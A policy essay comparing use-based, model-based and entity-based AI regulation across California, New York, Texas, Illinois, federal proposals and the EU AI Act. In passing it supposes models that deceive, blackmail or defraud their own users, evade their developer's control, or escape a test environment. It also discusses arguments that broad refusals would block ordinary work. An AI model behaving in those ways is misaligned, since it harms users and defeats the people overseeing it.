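In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argued for regulating use by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but legislators do not write special rules for making hammers. Perault added that the protocols behind websites and email developed without regulatory duties, while people who broke the law online were still held accountable. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, had already likened an AI model to a word processor or a calculator in a submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He argued that the maker of such a tool cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an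 essay titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

The comparison to a hammer works for the loan applicant who asks a chatbot for false payslips. It works less well for a system that does something nobody requested, because a hammer does nothing on its own. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this or do much about it. Users may even be the victims, for instance if the model blackmails or defrauds them, and a rule for users would then make little sense. In 2026, tests of AI models produced harm that no user had intended.

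Perault's comparison with hammers also assumes that AI is like a simple tool, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Legislators regulate how companies make drugs, though not how they make hammers, and the Autopilot cases show that a manufacturer can share responsibility for a driver's mistake.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, compares AI systems to people in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He writes that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes what people do and does not lock them up as a precaution. This comparison suits autonomous systems better than the hammer does. But the law cannot punish an AI agent, so a rule about its acts still has to make some person or company responsible.

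Stoica's proposals accept much of this. He wants continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in the real world, duties that grow with a system's autonomy, and some testing before release as a baseline. He also notes that society requires drivers and doctors to qualify before they start work. His disagreement with SB 1047 is therefore largely about how much weight to give tests before release, and less about whether AI companies should have duties.

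### Whether existing law is enough

Perault also claims that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for people who use AI, so the state should focus on enforcing them, for example by training prosecutors. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for banning fake reviews without pursuing the makers of the models that can write them. The essay notes that a model could hardly distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

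This argument works well for ordinary crimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want rules for developers, agree that identity fraud and the distribution of sexual images of children are already illegal. A court can send a fraudster to prison and order repayment. If an existing offence covers the act, a special AI version may add little.

The argument is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 covered. A court cannot undo mass casualties, and few individuals could pay for $500 million of damage. Someone planning a biological attack may not expect to survive it, so the threat of prison may not deter them. A legislature therefore has a reason to require precautions beforehand.

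This reason is only as strong as the evidence that such harms are likely. When legislators debated SB 1047, the Assembly committee described its targets as "models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Perault wants new laws to address risks supported by evidence, with benefits that exceed their costs. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that regulation could do more harm than the risks it is meant to reduce. But some of the evidence they want would come from the tests that the bill required. The bill's supporters could fairly reply that a developer is in the best position to find out what its own model can do, and may have little reason to publish bad news.

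Existing law covers more than crimes by users. Tort law already gives companies a general duty to take reasonable care, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that SB 1047 may have partly written down that duty in more specific terms. Arguing that existing law is sufficient therefore does not show that only the user should pay. A jury could find the developer negligent, as a Florida jury found Tesla partly at fault for a driver's crash. Without a statute, the developer would know less in advance about what a court would expect.

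### Whether safety depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against rules for models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how a model will operate. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks the recipient into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the web page or attachment is malicious, and the attacker doesn't have to show it to the model. A model that never helped with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails, even for honest businesses.

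Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In early 2024 they judged that the alarming information was already available online, and that a terrorist's harder problems were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the resulting agent. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask a model would be about general biology, so a model that reliably refused to help would have to refuse almost all bioengineering questions. They recommend putting most defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

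Stoica adds that developers cannot test a system with tools that do not exist yet, or in every setting where someone may later use it. Legislators cannot anticipate every use either. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that no one could count all the uses of ChatGPT, and that some risks were inherent in the model. He compared regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole. Harris and Stoica agree that nobody can predict every use, but Harris concludes that the law must cover the model.

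Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the difficulty with Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, credit, insurance and other services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed both to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. An employer who drafted a job description with a chatbot might have needed them too. The bill would have covered many harmless activities to reach a few harmful ones, and the businesses writing the assessments often would not have understood the technology.

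A developer also doesn't need to foresee every use to take useful precautions. SB 1047 required reasonable care against a short list of disasters, and a company can test whether its model gives expert help with a pathogen without knowing who will ask. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model, and others in the system around it or the place where people use it.

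Narayanan and Kapoor make several such concessions. They limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They note that a company hosting a model can examine hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more about a user's purpose than a single request does, so they suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. They also say that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, although they know of no legal tool to require this. Their essay therefore argues well against relying on a model's refusals, but it does little to justify leaving developers without duties.

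### Small firms and open models

Howard and Perault both say that rules for models would hurt small companies. Perault writes that a large firm can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while startups, which he calls "Little Tech," cannot. Howard expected that the cost of audits, fees and legal advice would keep new companies out, and that fear of penalties would discourage people from sharing models openly.

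The thresholds in SB 1047 address much of this. A startup would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million on computing power to train its own model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost threshold because critics had warned that cheaper computing would bring more models above 10²⁶ operations. The Assembly committee also assured open-source programmers that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer still controlled, so models they downloaded would not need a built-in kill switch.

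But SB 1047 could still have hurt small firms indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models that large companies release for free. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that copies of its model did not cause critical harm, and to consider in its safety protocol what might happen if someone removed the safeguards. A cautious company might have stopped releasing its weights, and the bill's thresholds would not have protected a startup that depended on those weights. It is uncertain whether a company would have stopped, because the bill required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for everything other people did with their models.

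The other objection is that rules on models are hard to enforce. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them or monitor what users do with them. Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that no single government can control which capabilities exist, because AI research is global and its methods are public. A California law would not stop someone abroad from training a similar model.

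These facts are equally a problem for a rule about use. If a model runs on a private computer, the police may not learn of any misuse until after the harm, and they may never identify the person responsible. That makes the period before release more important, because the developer is still easy to find and the state can still require tests. California cannot control every model, but most of the companies that could have trained a covered model in 2024 had good reason to do business there.

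In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard also proposed a middle position, which was to regulate systems rather than models. A model is a set of trained parameters, while a system is a product that lets people use the model. This would move the duty towards deployers and let researchers share models freely, but it would leave a dangerous model unregulated until someone had built a product with it. Howard later added that, according to the legislature's privacy committee, the drafters had originally meant their definition of artificial intelligence to describe systems.

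### Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based rules for the most advanced AI, instead of rules triggered mainly by models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

Their case against model-based triggers starts with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, just before the veto. The model works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Computation during training had become a worse guide to what a model could do, because computation during use now mattered too.

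The computation used in training is hard to measure. Companies use existing models to generate data for new ones, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count that work. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some work happens twice. If a model continues to learn after release, its training has no clear end. States could count computation differently, and companies would have a reason to keep models just under the limit.

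A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such properties. A company covered because of its spending has no such reason, since the rules apply whatever its test results.

Company-wide rules can also address dangers that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a security system, or a developer might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can describe how to make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Regulators can approve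 drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

One likely objection is that companies would split themselves up to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to another objection, that many people outside the largest firms will have dangerous capabilities if those capabilities become cheap. Newsom's complaint about small models applies to their proposal at least as strongly as it did to SB 1047.

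An entity-based trigger also determines only who has to comply. The duties could range from publishing some information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants, and the paper does not recommend a particular level. California's next law suggests that the severity of the duties mattered at least as much as the trigger in the political fight over SB 1047.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

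After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a new approach. Wiener then wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses two thresholds, one for a model's training compute and one for its developer's revenue. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that now includes fine-tuning and later training. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

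| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | Not required |
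| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, and the law now mostly requires developers to be open. Developers largely decide for themselves how to manage the risks, and the state can penalise them for breaking their own published rules.

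SB 53 still covers both misuse and system failure. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A model can contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which requires no human wrongdoer. The definition also includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The legislators wrote in their findings of risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". Because they put the duties on developers in either case, they did not have to decide which kind of harm was more likely.

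Newsom's signing of SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his veto message. Like SB 1047, SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of whether a model is used in a hospital or a toy shop. The two bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover. This suggests that the weight of SB 1047's duties was a larger obstacle than its lack of attention to use, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion. A more generous reading is that Newsom had asked for better evidence and received it in the experts' report, which SB 53 cites.

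The new definition also leaves gaps. SB 1047 included cyberattacks for which a model gave a person precise instructions, but SB 53 includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It therefore excludes attacks in which a hacker directs a model step by step, however much damage they cause. It also excludes thousands of small frauds, because they are not a single incident, and dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

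New York took a similar path. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The original bill used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Hochul wrote that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's division between frontier developers and large ones.

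Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York went further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules without a new statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act places no duties on deployers or ordinary users as a class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Both states dropped the strictest duties but kept developers as the target. However, an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that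 they consider too burdensome.

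## Texas and the White House: shielding developers from what others do

California and New York put duties on developers whether the harm comes from a user or from the model itself. Texas passed a law in 2025 that targets bad intentions instead. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. Both the law and the request rest largely on the view that the person with the unlawful purpose should answer for the harm.

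### What Texas prohibits

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, also known as House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. For most of its prohibitions, the state has to prove what the developer or deployer intended:

| What the Act prohibits | What the state has to prove |
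|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | The developer or deployer intentionally aimed at this |
| Discriminating against a protected group, such as a race, sex or age group | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Violating someone's constitutional rights | This was the "sole intent" |
| Making sexual images of children or illegal sexual deepfakes | This was the "sole intent" |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | The company intentionally developed or distributed such a system |

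"Sole intent" is a very demanding test. It covers an app built only to make sexual deepfakes. A general image generator that produces the same picture has many other purposes, so the test doesn't cover its developer.

In a hypothetical case under the discrimination rule, a warehouse company in Texas buys software that ranks job applicants, and a manager who doesn't want older workers sets it to rank anyone who left school before 1995 lower. The Act covers this because the company deployed the software with the intent to discriminate by age. The state's attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its policies, it pays nothing. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

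Now suppose nobody touches the settings. The software has learned from ten years of the company's hiring records, most of them about young men, and it ranks older applicants and women lower. The company may reject the same people as before, but it has probably not broken the Act. Lawyers call this outcome a disparate impact, which under the Act "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as emails showing that managers noticed the pattern and welcomed it. Only the state can enforce the Act, so the rejected applicants cannot sue under it, though federal employment law may give them a claim.

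Legislators knew about this second kind of harm. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, witnesses had told House committees that AI systems may "inadvertently" invade privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. The legislature still wrote a rule for what Stone would call an intentional cause, although the witnesses had described an inadvertent one. The impact assessments in an earlier Texas proposal, House Bill 1709, would have been better suited to unintended bias.

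### The Texas misuse defence

The Act also protects a defendant if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system affiliated with the defendant" in a prohibited way. In the warehouse example, the software's developer could use this defence against a claim over the manager's settings. It would rarely need the defence, because a developer that did not intend age discrimination has not broken the rule.

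The defence has no exception for a developer that knew what its customers were doing, or that could easily have removed the setting. A court might infer such an exception, but the text does not require it. The omission is hard to reconcile with one of the Act's stated purposes, to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks".

Other parts of the Act are more useful against careless companies. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand information about a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. A company also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including tests in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan had objected that laws triggered by a model's dangerous properties discourage companies from looking.

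Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement attached to the signed copy, he wrote that nobody yet knew what federal law would be. He told state agencies to make sure that Texas kept its federal funding if Congress did stop states from enforcing AI rules.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, is a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force of its own. Its last part concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The White House wants Congress to prevent states from doing three things:

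- regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security
- unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it
- penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models"

States could still enforce their general laws against developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. For example, a state could prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot, and sue the chatbot's developer for false advertising. But it could not make the developer test for fraud before release, or fine the developer because a customer committed fraud. States could also decide where companies may build data centres, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

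The White House wants companies to have some duties to protect children, even when a predator or the child's own behaviour is part of the cause of harm. It asks Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation on services that children are likely to use. For adults hurt by scams, it recommends more law enforcement.

The recommendations leave a gap in cases where a user does something catastrophic. Congress would create no new rulemaking body for AI and would rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards". National security agencies would gain enough expertise to understand the most advanced models and would plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. The framework would not require developers to test whether their models could help with weapons, and states would lose the power to require it. The White House argues for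 preemption on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies. That supports having a single set of rules, but it doesn't explain why those rules should require so little of developers.

### Websites and guns

Congress has shielded whole industries from lawsuits over other people's conduct before. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms so that, for example, the victim of a defamatory comment can sue the user who posted it but generally not the website that hosts it. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that this protection covers only material from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material. It has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

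A chatbot does not fit this scheme well. The user asks a question but does not write the answer, and the developer builds the model without choosing the words. According to Tran, no company had seriously relied on Section 230 in a case over AI-generated text as of April 2026. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme, OpenAI defended itself under ordinary defamation law and won. Tran suggests that AI companies would rather leave the question open than risk a ruling that takes the protection away.

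The White House's proposed shield depends on whether a third party broke the law, not on who wrote the content. It would cover a cyberattack or a poisoning as well as a publication, which makes it broader than Section 230. But it is also narrower in one respect, because it would not have applied in the radio host's case, where the false statement came from ChatGPT and no third party had committed a crime.

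The law on guns is a closer match. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil lawsuits against gun makers and sellers when someone uses a gun unlawfully. Congress passed it after American cities sued the industry over the cost of shootings. Victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue the gun maker Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

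The gun statute also allows lawsuits over defective designs. But if someone commits a crime by firing the gun, the law treats that act as the sole cause of the injury, even if a safer design might have prevented the shooting. The White House has proposed no such rule for deciding between design and misuse, and no exception for a company that knowingly supplies criminals.

Comparing AI with guns helps open-weight developers more than companies that host their own models. A gun maker cannot watch what a buyer does after the sale, and neither can a developer whose model people run on their own computers. A company that hosts its own model receives its users' messages, so it can see a user's plan to cause harm develop over repeated conversations.

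### When a design duty becomes liability for a user's act

Tran asks at what point a duty to design a product safely becomes liability for what third parties do with it. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. An operator without one breaks the law regardless of what its users do. Tran expects such specific duties to survive a federal ban on liability for third parties' conduct. Broader duties, such as continually monitoring users and adapting safeguards as their behaviour changes, would make it easier for a developer to argue that the state is punishing it for what its users do.

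The budgeting app's chatbot forged payslips for a loan applicant, and a state could respond by requiring every such app to have a filter for forged documents. That would clearly be a design duty, because an inspector could check for the filter before anyone had committed fraud. A fine for every forged payslip that customers sent to a bank would clearly penalise the company for its customers' crimes. A duty to keep the filter effective as forgers changed their methods would be harder to classify. The usual evidence of a violation would be that some forgers had succeeded, so the company could say that it was being penalised for what they did.

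Lawsuits for damages are even harder to classify. The bank can sue only after a customer has defrauded it, yet its complaint is about the company's own carelessness. American courts handle such cases by asking whether the design was defective and the misuse foreseeable, as the jury did when it divided the fault between Tesla and a distracted driver. It is unclear whether the White House would allow such a verdict. Negligence law applies to everybody, so it is one of the general laws that states may enforce against developers. But a verdict for the bank would make a developer pay for a third party's fraud, though "penalize" may not cover compensation.

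A state law that avoided this problem could still fall under the ban on regulating development. Requiring a developer to test its model for forgery before release would not penalise the developer for a customer's crime, but it would regulate how the developer builds the model. California's frontier law, SB 53, is vulnerable for the same reason. Together, the two bans would leave states little they could do in advance about misuse of the most powerful models, except where an older law on consumers or children applied.

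Tran thinks the effect would appear in legislatures before courts. Lawmakers who feared preemption would write narrow, specific requirements. These might well be clearer and easier to enforce, but they would limit what states could do about new kinds of harm.

### Ball's case for a shield

Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal for entity-based rules, has made a better case for a shield than the White House did. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse only if they accepted outside oversight. The arrangement would work as follows:

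1. A government commission licenses private organisations that set safety and security standards for AI developers.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them, which then audits it every year.
3. While it meets the standards, nobody can sue it in tort over harm that arises from a user's misuse of its models.
4. It loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

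The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection laws, or system failure inside the company. Ball thinks a developer should face a lawsuit if its model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people.

Much of Ball's argument concerns foreseeability. A railway has few foreseeable misuses, but people use intelligence for everything they do, so almost any misuse of a machine that supplies it is foreseeable. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one ape finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything that anyone later did with the water, sales would soon stop. For similar reasons, fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and a power company is liable for fires started by its badly maintained lines but not for crimes committed on the computers it powers.

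Ball also doubts that lawsuits would hold the right party responsible. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. The AI agent Manus, for example, came from a Chinese startup and ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest of the three for an American victim to sue, even if it contributed little to the harm. Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so other companies learn little from them. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

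The example of the spring is less convincing than it seems, because a negligence plaintiff must also show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. The phone company is also a doubtful comparison, since it carries the fraudster's words but does not compose them. Ball's argument about uncertainty is stronger. Without a statute, juries with no expertise would set the first detailed standards for AI developers, in whichever cases happened to reach them.

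The proposal is weakest on compensation. Few misusers could pay for a disaster, so its victims may get nothing if the developer is immune. Ball praises the federal vaccine programme, which shields manufacturers but pays injured people from a fund, with about 85% of the money reaching them. Ball's own outline includes no fund. Ball also offers a softer version, in which protection would end or weaken above a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. This would restore the right to sue over the worst disasters, where victims need it most.

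Developers might also choose the most lenient auditor. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission cancel a negligent auditor's licence, and every company that auditor had certified would then lose its protection. But a government might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI firms to lawsuits at once, and if the firms expected this, they would have less reason to avoid a lax auditor.

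The White House adopted the protection without requiring audits or certification in return, and its framework makes no exception for gross negligence. Phone and power companies, Ball's examples, are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the United States, and that regulation is much of the justification for their immunity.

### OpenAI and the Illinois bill

In Illinois, OpenAI supported a liability shield that would have covered more than user misuse. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if the developer had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had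 followed the protocol before release. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

Under these terms, a developer would escape liability even if it were grossly negligent, which Ball's scheme would not allow. No outsider would have to audit the protocol. The bill's definition of "critical harm" included weapons made with a model's help and acts that a model carried out "with no meaningful human intervention" and that would be crimes if a person committed them. In the second case there may be no user to blame, so this part of the bill cannot be justified by the usual argument for a shield, that whoever misused the model should answer for the harm.

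An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company hoped state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

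Two law professors were also critical. Anat Lior told Munis that the liability of companies engaged in highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on whether they were reckless, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". His criticism is to be expected, since he has helped legislators in other states write bills to increase developers' liability, but the bill's wording supports it.

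This shield would have protected developers whether a terrorist or the model itself was responsible, so OpenAI's support for it is evidence that companies first choose the rule they want and then find an account of blame to fit it. Anthropic's opposition complicates that view, because Anthropic trains similar models and would have had the same protection.

SB 3444 went to an Illinois Senate committee on 18 February and was still there in April (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). On 6 July Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, which requires the leading AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have outsiders audit their compliance every year (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Another Illinois proposal, H.B. 5044, would make chatbot providers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they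 had been careful. The privacy group EPIC (2026) testified in favor of it in May.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would leave in place state laws on the use and deployment of AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains.

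Unlike the White House, Obernolte and Trahan would replace state rules for developers with federal ones. Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

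DLA Piper warns that the draft could displace existing protections in three state laws on frontier developers. On audits, the federal rules would be stricter than the yearly check that Illinois later adopted. But a state that found the federal rules too weak could not add to them until the three years were over.

The line between development and deployment would also cause disputes of the kind Tran describes. Often the same company develops and deploys a model. If a state requires a companion chatbot to direct suicidal users to a helpline, the operator can comply by adding a filter to the app, which looks like deployment. But if the only reliable method is to train the model differently, the requirement starts to look like regulation of development.

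Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called it the best federal attempt so far to govern the most advanced systems, but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

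The Great American AI Act has not become law. In July, House members turned its provisions on audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with preemption of state laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

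## The European Union's AI Act: from intended uses to properties of models

American lawmakers have mostly chosen between rules for AI developers and penalties for people who misuse AI. The European Union (EU) regulates both uses and models in a single law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Companies selling AI for riskier uses, such as law enforcement, would have had to assess and reduce the dangers. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy tried to block those rules.

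In the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The developer of a language model and a company that builds a budgeting app on it are therefore both providers. A "deployer" is an organisation or professional that uses a system at work, such as an employer with hiring software. Someone who uses a chatbot privately has none of a deployer's duties.

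### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's advertising helps establish this purpose, along with its instructions and technical documents, so a company that markets a system for one use would have trouble relying on a manual that describes a narrower use.

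"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". It includes use without a bad motive, such as carelessness, and even problems that start when another AI system interacts with the product. An earlier wording from the European Parliament, in a text published by Digital Policy Alert, measured misuse against the purpose given in the provider's instructions, which would have made those instructions more important.

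Both terms matter most for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of its intended use and evaluate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. It must test the system before selling it, reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and keep studying how people use it afterwards. The provider is responsible only for risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

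Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and its instructions tell recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone.

- A recruiter who ranks the applicants and reads all the applications is using the software for its intended purpose. If it ranks women lower because of its training data, the provider should have looked for that risk.
- A busy recruiter who rejects everyone below the top twenty without reading further is misusing it in a foreseeable way. The provider could respond by making recruiters open each application before they can reject it.
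- A criminal who steals a copy, alters it to find applicants who sound desperate and offers them fake jobs for a fee is probably outside both definitions. The provider has no duty to plan for this, and the police would treat it as theft and fraud.

What counts as foreseeable can change. If thefts of this kind became common, the provider's own monitoring would reveal them, and it could no longer call them unforeseeable. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* used similar reasoning about the driver's strikeouts.

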